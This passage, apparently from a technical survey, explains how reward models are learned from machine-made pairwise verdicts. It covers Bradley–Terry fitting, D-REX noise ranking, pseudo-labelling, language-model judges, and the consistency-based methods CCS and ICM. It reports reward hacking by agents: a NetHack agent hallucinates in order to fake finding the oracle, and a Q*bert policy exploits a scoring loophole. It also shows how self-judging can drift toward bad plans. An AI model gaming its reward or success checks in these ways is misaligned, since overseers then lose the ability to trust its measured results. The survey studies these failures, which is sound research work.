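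Suppose the agent orders the four years exactly as the owners do and gives the same verdict on a pair every time. No finite scores maximise the likelihood, so the analyst subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood, equal to a tenth of the sum of the squared scores. With one verdict per pair, the fitted scores are 1.75 for A, 0.55 for C, −0.55 for B and −1.75 for D. These scores are almost evenly spaced, but the owners' values are 8, 7, 6 and 1, where the last gap is five times as large as each of the others. Repeating the questions doesn't help, because the fitted gap grows with the number of verdicts even if the agent's preference stays the same. For one pair of years on its own, with the same penalty, a single verdict gives a gap of 1.6 and ten identical verdicts give a gap of 3.4.

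With a more restricted scoring rule, an analyst can infer some distances from order alone. If the analyst assumes that value is reward minus a fixed multiple of cost, the owners' ordering of the four years is possible only if the multiple lies between 1.67 and 3. (The true multiple is 2.) More years would narrow the range. These distances come from the assumed form of the rule, and they are wrong if that form is wrong.

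This is a practical problem when a language model answers its own questions. If it always gives its most likely reply, it behaves like the comparer that never wavers. If it samples its replies, a setting called the *temperature* controls how random they are. Suppose the model chooses between two one-letter answers and picks A over C 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, it would pick A 88 per cent of the time, because halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. The fitted gap between A and C would double with no change in the model's preferences.

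If the chance of choosing $i$ over $j$ is $\sigma(\beta(u_i - u_j))$, where $u$ is the comparer's utility and $\beta$ its steadiness, the verdicts determine only the product $\beta u$. This might not matter much if $\beta$ were the same for every pair, since the scores would then be proportional to the utilities. But some comparisons are easier than others. Almost any comparer that values reward will choose A⁺ over A, because A⁺ has the same cost and one more unit of reward. If it does so 99 times out of 100, the score gap for that pair is 4.6. If it finds the trade-off between A and D confusing and chooses A only 90 times out of 100, the gap is 2.2, even though the owners value A seven units above D and only one unit below A⁺. A similar problem arises if the comparer weights cost differently from one question to the next.

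The gaps between fitted Bradley–Terry scores therefore need not match the utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from choices between lotteries. Those utilities measure how much risk an agent will accept to get a better outcome, while the gaps measure how reliably it picks one outcome over another. Two agents could be equally willing to take risks and still have very different Bradley–Terry scores because one answers more erratically.

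Large gaps are also hard to estimate. With 100 comparisons, the pair that one side wins 73 per cent of the time has an estimated gap of 0.99, with a standard error of 0.23. If one side wins 99 of the 100, the estimated gap is 4.6 and the standard error is about 1, because the estimate depends on a single loss.

### When the model is the wrong one

Statistical theory about the Bradley–Terry model usually assumes that the verdicts come from scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the data instead, whether people or AI systems supplied the labels. It shows that some set of scores fits exactly if and only if each outcome can be given a positive number $h$ such that the odds of $i$ over $j$ equal $h(i)/h(j)$ for every compared pair. For three outcomes, this means that the odds of A over C, C over B and B over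 A must multiply to 1. In the worked example, these odds are 2.70, 2.70 and 0.136, and their product is 1.00. When A and B split evenly, the product is 7.3, so no set of scores fits exactly.

There is one way of collecting data that guarantees a fit. If winners and losers come from two separate sources, and each pair joins independent draws from the two, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. The score of an outcome is then

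$$r(x) = \log \frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the chances that the source of winners and the source of losers produce it. This covers some of the cases in which a rule supplies the verdicts. A developer might ask one language model for careful year-long plans and another for careless ones, and label every careful plan the winner without comparing any of them. A plan that makes up 4 per cent of the careful set and 1 per cent of the careless set would get a score of $\log 4$, or about 1.4. But the score picks up every difference between the two sources. If the careful plans also tend to be longer, greater length will tend to raise a plan's score. A perfect fit is therefore compatible with measuring the wrong thing.

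The guarantee fails if the developer makes each winner by editing a loser, because the two are then not independent. Pukdee and colleagues give this as an example of data for which the model may be wrong. They concede that independence is hard to test when the outcomes are as complicated as text.

When no scores fit exactly, training still settles on an answer. Pukdee and colleagues show that the reward-model loss equals

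$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + Z\; \mathbb{E}_{\{i,j\}}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( P(i \succ j) \,\big\|\, \sigma(r_i - r_j) \big) \Big],$$

where $C$ and $Z$ do not depend on the scores. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero when they are identical. With enough data, training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the comparer's actual choice frequencies. The average runs over pairs in proportion to how often the data include them, so what counts as closest depends on which pairs somebody chose to compare.

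How often the agent compares each pair can decide the whole ranking, even when its preferences stay the same. In the cycle from the earlier table, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each 73 per cent of the time. If the agent compares every pair equally often, all three years tie. If it compares A with B only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the scores become 0.73 for A, 0 for C and −0.73 for B. The fit then predicts that A beats B 81 per cent of the time, although A actually loses to B 73 per cent of the time. Comparing C with B less often instead would put B on top.

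Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation with 16 items. They trained networks on verdicts that followed a Bradley–Terry model and on verdicts altered so that no set of scores could fit them, without changing the closest set of scores. In both cases, the learned scores approached that closest set as the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the ordinary verdicts, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points on the altered ones, because more data cannot remove the part of the error that comes from using the wrong model.

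### How much data the fit needs

Fang and colleagues report that comparing randomly chosen pairs is enough to estimate all $n$ scores in a table accurately if the number of pairs grows in proportion to $n \log n$. The number of comparisons needed for sorting grows at the same rate, but here later comparisons can correct an early mistake.

For reward models, Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that matter. The *margin* of a pair is the true gap between its scores, $\Delta^*$. An estimate gets the order right whenever its error is smaller than the margin, so pairs with large margins tolerate more error. *Connectivity*, $\lambda$, is a graded version of the requirement that a chain of comparisons link all the outcomes. It is the smallest possible value of

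$$\frac{\text{average squared disagreement between } f \text{ and } g \text{ about the gaps in the training pairs}}{\text{variance of } f - g \text{ over the outcomes to be ranked}},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are any two scoring functions that the network could learn. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, two very different ways of scoring the outcomes can look almost identical on the training data. For a simple table of scores, it is exactly zero when the comparison graph falls into separate pieces. With high probability, the share of pairs that the learned scores put in the right order is at least

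$$\Pr\big(|\Delta^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D \cdot \mathrm{Comp}}{k^2 \lambda}$$

for any $k > 0$. Here $D$ is a constant, and $\mathrm{Comp}$ is larger for more flexible networks and typically shrinks as the number of verdicts grows.

In their simulations, spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order made the order much easier to learn from few comparisons. Connectivity dropped sharply when the losers in the training pairs came almost entirely from the worst outcomes or almost entirely from the best. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but accuracy could also be poor when connectivity was high. Choosing pairs to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large. For the warehouse agent, this suggests that comparing every good year with an obvious disaster would be a poor use of questions.

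The researchers also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public collections of paired texts and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to test data (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

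Pukdee and colleagues read these figures as showing that margin and connectivity both matter. SHP did better than the two safety-focused collections despite its smaller margins, and UltraFeedback did best with high values of both. But four collections can't establish much. PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite a smaller margin and about a quarter of the connectivity, and the UltraFeedback model had an advantage because it was tested on the kind of data it was trained on. The correct answers in the test also came from another reward model, so the accuracy column measures agreement with that model.

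## Training a reward model on verdicts made by machine

Developers usually fit a reward model in order to train a *policy*, the part of an agent that chooses its actions, to bring about outcomes with high scores. As the policy changes, it produces outcomes unlike those in the original comparisons, so many methods alternate between fitting the reward model and training the policy.

### The training loop

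Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, ran this loop without any human verdicts. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. At first there was almost nothing to compare, so the arm spent 18 warm-up attempts earning reward for reaching situations unlike those it had already been in. After that, each round of the pairwise version went like this:

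1. The arm attempts the task once, for up to 500 steps, and the program stores every step with an image of the scene.
2. The program draws four pairs of images at random from everything in storage.
3. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) receives each pair with a description of the task, and chooses the image that shows more progress.
4. The reward model trains on all the verdicts so far, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
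5. The program recalculates the reward of the stored steps with the new reward model, and the policy trains on those rewards by reinforcement learning.

The new policy begins the next round with another attempt. After 182 rounds, the vision-language model had given at most 728 verdicts, about as many as the 700 human answers per task in Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments.

Repeating step 1 matters because a reward model is only reliable for outcomes similar to those it was trained on. If the policy develops a new behaviour that the reward model overrates, new comparisons can correct the mistake. Some methods save effort by fitting the reward model only once, but they lose this protection.

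But new comparisons help only if the verdicts are correct. Without people, the verdicts in step 3 can come from a rule, the reward model itself or a language model, and each tends to make different kinds of errors.

### More noise means worse

The noise rule in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* belongs to a method called D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), by Brown, Goo and Niekum. It begins with recordings of someone, or some program, doing a task imperfectly. A network learns to copy the recorded behaviour, and the result is a cloned policy $\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}$. The method then mixes in random actions:

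$$\pi_\varepsilon(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a \mid s) + \varepsilon\, U(a),$$

where $U$ picks an action uniformly at random and $\varepsilon$ is the noise level. For simulated robots, the researchers ran the policy five times at each of 20 noise levels. Any run with less noise counts as better than any run with more, so those 100 runs yield 4,750 verdicts. A reward model trains on the verdicts, and a new policy then trains on the reward model.

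The new policy beat the best recording on eight of nine tasks. The table gives true scores for six of them.

| Task | Best recording | Cloned policy | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Hopper (robot) | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −10 |

These figures slightly overstate the method's performance. Each D-REX score is the best of three training runs, and choosing the best run requires the true score. On Q*bert, the policy found a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. On Pong, D-REX did worse than the cloned policy it started from and no better than an agent that received a point for every step it survived.

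D-REX assumes that the recorded behaviour is better than acting at random, and that adding noise to the clone makes it worse on average until it is no better than random. Brown and colleagues plotted the clone's true score against the noise level and found a nearly steady decline. Such a decline is plausible for a robot that has to keep its balance, but less plausible for the warehouse. Suppose the agent clones a policy that produces years like D, with a reward of 15 and a cost of 7, and that random actions mostly leave the robots standing still. With some noise, the year might have a reward of 8 and a cost of 2. The owners would value that year at 4 and year D at 1, but the noise rule would rank the noisy year below D.

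The rule also can't detect the demonstrator's bad habits. The reward model learns to reward whatever becomes rarer as noise increases. If the demonstrator always skipped a safety check, the least noisy runs would skip it most often, and the reward model would tend to reward skipping it.

A reward model trained on machine verdicts may rank runs correctly but get the gaps between their returns wrong. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) proves that with one run at each of three noise levels, the D-REX loss puts the middle run's return exactly halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0, 50 and 100 per cent therefore give the same returns as levels of 0, 1 and 100 per cent. The rule always gives the same verdict on a pair, so its verdicts don't show how much better one run is than the other. Across five Atari games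 and five robot tasks, the true score usually followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased. Such a curve explained 99.6 per cent of the variation in the score on average, compared with 81.2 per cent under D-REX's assumption.

Their own method therefore does not use comparisons. It learns a rough reward function from the recordings, uses it to estimate how fast the return falls as noise increases, fits an S-shaped curve to the estimates, and trains the final reward model to reproduce the curve. On three robot tasks, the resulting rewards correlated with the true ones at about 0.95, compared with about 0.75 for D-REX. The gain depends on the rough reward function being accurate enough to estimate the curve, and that function is learned from the same imperfect recordings.

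Adding noise also can't lower a policy's reward below what completely random actions earn. A follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), points out that a policy that moves backwards earns even less, and looks at other ways of making bad trajectories. Noise could therefore give the reward model examples of a warehouse run clumsily for a year, but hardly ever of one run in a skilfully harmful way.

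*PROF* (2025) still uses noise, but only to help choose among candidate reward functions that a language model has written as code. It scores each candidate based on how often expert trajectories receive more reward than other recorded trajectories and more than noisy copies of themselves. It keeps the assumption that the noisy copy is worse.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, drop the assumption that bad behaviour is random and suppose instead that several demonstrators mix the same good policy with the same bad one, in unknown proportions. Their method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator took each action, then uses these predictions to estimate how likely each action is to be good. It re-estimates each demonstrator's skill as the share of their actions that look good, and repeats. In simulated control tasks, this worked about as well as training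 on the good actions alone, even when only 5 to 15 per cent of each demonstrator's actions were good.

However, the method needs at least one answer from an expert. The data can show that there are two kinds of behaviour, but swapping the labels "good" and "bad" would fit the data equally well, so without an expert's answer the ranking could be reversed.

### A reward model that labels its own pairs

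Verdicts can also come from the reward model being trained. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) starts with a few hundred labelled pairs of segments and many more unlabelled pairs from the agent's past behaviour, so the method is only partly unlabelled. After some training on the labelled pairs, the reward model predicts a winner for each unlabelled pair. The training program treats this prediction, called a *pseudo-label*, as if a person had provided it.

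Wrong pseudo-labels could do a lot of damage, so the method keeps only those where the model is confident. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted winner, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[ -\log p \;\cdot\; \mathbb{1}(p > \tau) \big],$$

where the expectation runs over unlabelled pairs, $\lambda$ sets their weight, and the last factor is 1 if $p$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The experiments used thresholds of 0.99 and 0.999, which correspond to score gaps of 4.6 and 6.9. Park and colleagues also cropped segments at random to get more training data, on the assumption that a person would give the same verdict on a slightly shorter or shifted clip. (For a long outcome this could go wrong if the crop removes the accident.)

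On a robotic manipulation task with a few hundred labels, the method succeeded almost every time, compared with about half the time for the method it builds on. A program generated the labels from the true reward, so they contained none of the mistakes a person would make.

A threshold removes pairs the model is unsure about, which is useful only if the model tends to be unsure when it is wrong. Suppose the warehouse agent's few labelled pairs happened to be between years with similar costs, and its reward model learned to score years by reward alone. It would then give these verdicts:

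| Pair | Predicted winner | Confidence | Kept at 0.99? | Owners' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | D | 99.97% | Yes | C |
| A and D | D | 99.3% | Yes | A |
| B and C | B | 99.3% | Yes | C |
| B and D | D | 95.3% | No | B |
| A and C | A | 95.3% | No | A |
| A and B | B | 88.1% | No | A |

The filter keeps three wrong verdicts and discards the only correct one. Training on the three then widens the gaps between those years' scores, which can push more pairs over the threshold. The policy also learns to produce years like D, so such years make up more of the agent's experience. Researchers call this *confirmation bias*, because the model is trained on its own early mistakes.

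Each pseudo-label has little effect, though, because a verdict the model already predicted barely changes its scores. If the owners said that A beats D, their answer would change the scores about 150 times as much as the pseudo-label does. A handful of the owners' labels can therefore undo many pseudo-labels if they cover the right pairs. Park and colleagues request labels where several copies of the reward model disagree. This is sensible for most purposes, but if every copy ignores cost, they will all agree about A and D, and the owners won't be asked about that pair.

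*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) later applied pseudo-labels to language models, using 611 labelled pairs of replies and 20,786 unpaired replies. The method finds the score that best separates winners from losers among the labelled pairs, then counts each unpaired reply as a winner if it scores above that threshold and as a loser if it scores below. In comparisons judged by GPT-4-Turbo and corrected for length, a version of Mistral 7B trained on this data beat reference replies 26.7 per cent of the time, against 18.2 per cent for the best competing method. With Llama 3 8B, however, the method was level with an older self-training method (14.8 against 14.9 per cent). The unpaired replies were also detailed and well organised, so some of the improvement may come from imitating them rather than from better knowledge of which replies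 people prefer.

To limit confirmation bias, Lee and colleagues put nearly all the weight on the labelled pairs at first and shift it to the pseudo-labels as training proceeds. In a test with 6,113 labelled pairs, this schedule gave a win rate of 30.0 per cent. Weighting the two equally throughout gave 29.3 per cent, and putting 90 per cent of the weight on pseudo-labels from the start gave 27.5 per cent, so relying on pseudo-labels too early did only a little harm.

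*DeDPO* (2026) uses machine labels to train image generators and considers two sources for them. One is the generator's own preference between two images, again with a filter that drops pairs where the preference is close to even. These labels change as the generator learns. The other source is a separate vision-language model, whose labels stay fixed once training starts, so they can't drift or improve.

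### A language model as the comparer

A separate language model adds knowledge that neither the recordings nor the reward model contains. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Motif* using NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. The game is long, and most actions have no immediate effect on the score. Between 10 and 20 per cent of its screens show a short message such as "The door opens", and the researchers used these messages as captions.

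The researchers prompted Llama 2 70B to compare pairs of captions. For each pair, it first summarised what it knew about the game and then chose the better caption or neither. The researchers used these verdicts to train a reward model to score captions, with a verdict of "neither" pulling the two scores together. They then set low scores to zero to remove some of the noise, and reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same game so that the agent couldn't keep earning reward by triggering one message over and over. After that, they kept the reward model fixed and trained an agent on its scores by reinforcement learning.

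The agent that trained only on this reward got a higher game score than an agent that trained on the game score itself, and an agent that trained on both scored higher still. On two tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on the task's own reward never succeeded, while agents trained on the caption reward made significant progress. The caption reward probably helps because it comes early. Opening a door earns no points, but it often leads to places where the agent can earn them, and Llama 2's verdicts reflected this. The agent that trained on the score alone rushed down into the dungeon before it was strong enough, while the one that trained on the caption reward alone killed more monsters and lived longer.

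The language model was given no scores, but the captions came from games played by agents that had trained on the score, so the data contained the kinds of events that score-seeking agents meet. The default prompt also mentioned maximising the score, killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the dungeon. With a prompt that gave no information about the game, performance was clearly lower but still good.

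The unintended behaviour appeared in the hardest task, where the agent had to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. Nobody had reported real progress on this task without human demonstrations. An agent trained on both rewards succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, kill it and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. While hallucinating, the agent sees monsters as other characters. It then stayed close to a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle, and the game's software recorded a success.

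Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that two rewards produce bad behaviour when combined, though each leads to acceptable behaviour separately. The agent trained on the task reward alone never found the trick, presumably because it didn't survive long enough or learn to fight well enough. The caption reward gave the agent trained on both rewards those skills, and the task reward made the trick worth learning. Better verdicts on captions probably wouldn't have prevented this, since the flaw was in the test for success. When the researchers changed the task so that hallucinated oracles didn't count, the agent still performed well, though with a lower success rate.

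Rewording the prompt also made a large difference. With a prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agent went down into the dungeon to look for the real oracle. Small shifts in the verdicts can thus change the policy entirely, and this would be hard to predict from the prompts. Deliberate changes, however, worked roughly as intended. Adding a preference for agents that maximise their gold led to 106 per cent more gold, and adding one for agents that engage in combat led to 150 per cent more kills.

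More recent comparers can judge images directly, so the task no longer needs captions. They can also put several images in order at once. Katkuri and colleagues compared pairwise verdicts with rankings of three, four or five images. For rankings they used the *Plackett–Luce model*, which extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The comparer picks the best of all the outcomes, then the best of the rest, and so on:

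$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \cdots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

If A, C and B have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A has a 67 per cent chance of coming first, and C then has a 73 per cent chance of beating B, so the ranking A, C, B has a probability of 49 per cent. With two outcomes, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. A ranking of five outcomes implies ten pairwise verdicts from one question. But a ranking can't contain a cycle, so it can't show any inconsistency that separate questions would have revealed.

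GPT-5.6 Luna made the comparisons. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts at the end of training, averaged over five runs, with standard errors.

| Source of reward | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one question each | 89 ± 5 | 39 ± 21 | 38 ± 16 |
| Pairs, analysis first (RL-VLM-F) | 92 ± 5 | 39 ± 16 | 28 ± 12 |
| Rankings of three | 74 ± 11 | 40 ± 16 | 22 ± 6 |
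| Rankings of four | 86 ± 4 | 48 ± 19 | 41 ± 18 |
| Rankings of five | 81 ± 10 | 54 ± 13 | 26 ± 6 |
| True reward | 86 ± 10 | 100 ± 0 | 88 ± 8 |

Katkuri and colleagues' conclusion that rankings are competitive with pairs seems fair, but the figures don't show that rankings are better. The best ranking size differs from task to task, and a developer would not know it in advance. The researchers also split each ranking into pairs and trained on those with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Of nine comparisons between this method and Plackett–Luce on the same kind of ranking, one favoured Plackett–Luce at $p = 0.045$, which rose to 0.405 after correction for multiple comparisons.

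Results varied much more between tasks than between methods. On the drawer task, machine verdicts did as well as the true reward, but on the door and button tasks, every method fell far short of it. The researchers had to try several tasks and camera angles to find ones that worked, and the vision-language models they tried had particular trouble with grasping. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policies in a preliminary test. Each verdict also concerned a single image, which shows how far open the drawer is but not what the arm did to open it.

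### When the policy is also the judge

The same language model can write replies and judge them, serving as both policy and comparer. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B on some human-written examples, then had it write several replies to each request and grade them. They paired the best reply to each request with the worst and trained the model on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the preferred replies without fitting a separate reward model. The updated model then wrote and graded new replies. Over three rounds, both its replies and its grading improved, although the replies also got longer.

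The usual explanation for how a model can learn from itself is that judging is often easier than doing, a guiding principle that Klissarov and colleagues also adopt. Llama 2 could identify opening a door as promising without working out which keys to press. If a policy writes a good plan 30 per cent of the time, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one of four plans is good. A judge that reliably picks out a good one can therefore provide much better examples than the policy's typical output, and training on them makes good plans more common.

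The objection is that a model that makes a mistake in planning may make the same mistake in judging. If the warehouse agent gives too little weight to injuries when it writes a plan, it will probably do the same when it grades one. A separate judge can also be wrong, but it is less likely to be wrong about exactly the plans the policy tends to write.

A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose the agent starts by producing each of the four warehouse years equally often. In each round, training multiplies the probability of a year by $e$ to the power of its grade, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is the ideal result of maximising the grade with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. One judge uses the owners' exchange rate, and the other subtracts only half a unit of reward for each unit of cost.

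| Round | Good judge: average grade | Good judge: value to owners | Bad judge: average grade | Bad judge: value to owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.50 | 5.50 | 9.63 | 5.50 |
| 1 | 7.57 | 7.57 | 11.05 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 7.85 | 7.85 | 11.35 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 7.95 | 7.95 | 11.45 | 1.25 |

With the good judge, progress stalls after the first round. By the end, the agent produces year A 95 per cent of the time, so most pairs of plans are identical and comparing them teaches it little. With the bad judge, performance collapses because the agent ends up producing year D 95 per cent of the time. The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that both judges stay the same throughout. When the judge is the policy, each round of training also changes the judge, for better or worse.

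The measured effects of self-labelling are less dramatic in practice. Lee and colleagues tested SPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly labels its own replies and trains on the results. With 611 labelled pairs, Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 18.2 per cent with SPA, compared with 17.0 with DPO on the labelled pairs alone. With 6,113 pairs, the figures were 19.1 and 18.0. In a medical version of the test with about 1,100 labelled pairs, SPA's raw win rate was much higher than DPO's (10.1 against 4.8 per cent), but its rate was lower after correcting for length (6.7 against 8.7). This suggests that its replies had become longer without becoming better. But a method without self-labelling showed the same pattern, so self-labelling may not be the cause. Lee and colleagues warn that repeated self-labelling can amplify a model's errors, but these results show small gains and no collapse.

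A developer can't tell the two judges in the calculation apart by watching the grades, because the average grade rises every round with both. Asking the owners about a few pairs would help, but only if the judges disagree on at least one of them. Both judges prefer A to C, for instance, so a pair such as A and D is needed to reveal which one is wrong.

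## Finding an ordering through consistency alone

A reward model learns the errors in the judgments it is trained on. Searching for answers that are consistent with each other is meant to avoid this, because it doesn't assume that any single judgment is correct. The approach was first applied to truth, which has a simple logical structure because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

### Looking for truth by its shape

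*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which looks for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way to its output.

For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" ($x^+$) and another that answers "No" ($x^-$), and record the activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A probe then turns each activation into a probability $p(x)$ that the text is true. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

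$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The consistency loss pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 incur no loss, while 0.9 and 0.8 incur a loss of 0.49. Giving every text a probability of 0.5 also incurs no consistency loss, but it is useless, so the confidence loss penalises it by 0.25 per question. The confidence loss alone could be minimised by giving both answers a probability of 0, which is also useless, but the consistency loss penalises that by 1.

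Across ten datasets and five models, the probe's average accuracy was 71.2 per cent. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on the true answers reached 83.7 per cent. When the researchers tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of direct answers from one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy stayed about the same.

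However, the losses don't determine which end of the direction means "true". The researchers used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, which requires knowing the answers. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the "true" end, because if half of a set of unrelated statements are true, for instance, "P and Q" will usually be false.

### From truth to rank

Stoehr and colleagues adapted the method to rankings. In most versions, each item gets its own text, such as "The size of Canada is" followed by a blank, and the probe turns the activation at the blank into a score $s$ between 0 and 1. One of their losses for a pair of items is

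$$\min\big(\max(0,\, s_A - s_B + m),\; \max(0,\, s_B - s_A + m)\big),$$

where the margin $m$ was 0.2. This simplifies to $\max(0,\, m - |s_A - s_B|)$, so the loss is zero whenever the two scores are at least 0.2 apart, whichever is higher. What makes the task hard is that a single direction has to separate all the pairs at once.

A second loss takes three items at a time and requires one of them to be clearly closer to one of the other two. A third applies to the whole list and pushes the probe to use each rank exactly once. The researchers tested these on tasks such as ordering countries by size, adjectives by intensity and product reviews by how favourable they were. With two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, the probes ranked items better than prompting did, and the three-item loss worked best. The gap was narrower with MPT-7B, a much larger model.

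The test behind these results was generous, because the researchers counted a ranking and its reverse as the same and scored whichever direction fitted better. A random ordering of four items would get 69 per cent of the pairs right on average. The scoring would also treat the owners' ordering of the warehouse years (A, C, B, D) the same as its reverse, which puts the worst year first. Conjunctions don't help, because the reverse of a coherent ordering is just as coherent.

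### A search for preferences

Soon after CCS appeared, Kaarel Hänni proposed, on behalf of a research team, that the same approach might reveal a model's preferences. If a model assigns utilities to outcomes but nobody knows them, there are no labels for training an ordinary probe. But researchers could still train a probe to find something that behaves like a preference.

The model would read descriptions of two lotteries, and the probe would look for a feature in the model's activations that indicates which one the model prefers. Each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would become a term in the loss. The completeness term, for example, would penalize answers that don't reverse when the two lotteries are swapped. Alternatively, the probe could look for utilities directly, using a loss that pushes the utility of a lottery towards the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability.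 An even chance of year A or year D should then have a utility halfway between those of A and D.

This was a proposal, and the team had not run any of the new experiments when Hänni published it. He also pointed out that many things other than preferences satisfy the same axioms, which is a serious problem.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues search for consistent labels instead of a direction in the activations. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), starts from a list of claims, such as "Year A is better than year C", and looks for the set $D$ of true and false labels with the highest score:

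$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

The sum measures *mutual predictability*. It adds up the log-probability that the language model gives to each claim $x_i$'s label $y_i$ when given all the other claims with their labels. In the researchers' example, a model given the label "true" for "honesty is more harmless than lying" can predict the same label for "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$. For comparisons, only the two orders of the same pair can contradict each other, so a cycle of three verdicts doesn't count as a contradiction, although it might make the labels harder to predict.

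There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, favouring claims about items it has already labelled, and the model chooses the likelier label given the current ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, the method tries every consistent combination for those two claims and keeps the one with the highest score.
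4. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by an amount $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$. The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on, so the method becomes less and less willing to accept a lower score.
5. It returns to step 2, and may revisit claims that already have labels.

The language model then trains on the finished labels. Starting with entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately on one benchmark, because later steps could correct them. For comparisons, removing the check for contradictions nearly always led the search to give every claim the same label, which is easy to predict but doesn't show which item is better.

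The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks. The GSM8K task is to judge whether solutions to school maths problems are correct, TruthfulQA tests claims about common misconceptions, and the Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies.

| Benchmark | CCS | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on the benchmark's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
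| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

Alpaca is the only one of the three that concerns preferences, and there ICM beat human labels by 2.5 percentage points. Those labels came from one person per pair, while the test answers were the majority vote of four people. The result shows that ICM's labels brought the model closer to a panel's opinion than single annotators' labels did, not that ICM found something better than human opinion.

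The researchers also used a variant of ICM to train a chatbot. A pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, labelled 5,000 pairs of replies according to whether one was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. They trained a second chatbot in the same way using high-quality human labels. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus gave the two chatbots about the same score on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on maths and code.

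This is the strongest evidence that a reward model can learn a useful ordering of replies without human verdicts. But people still chose the three criteria, the grader was a reward model from the same company, and the items were single replies rather than long sequences of events.

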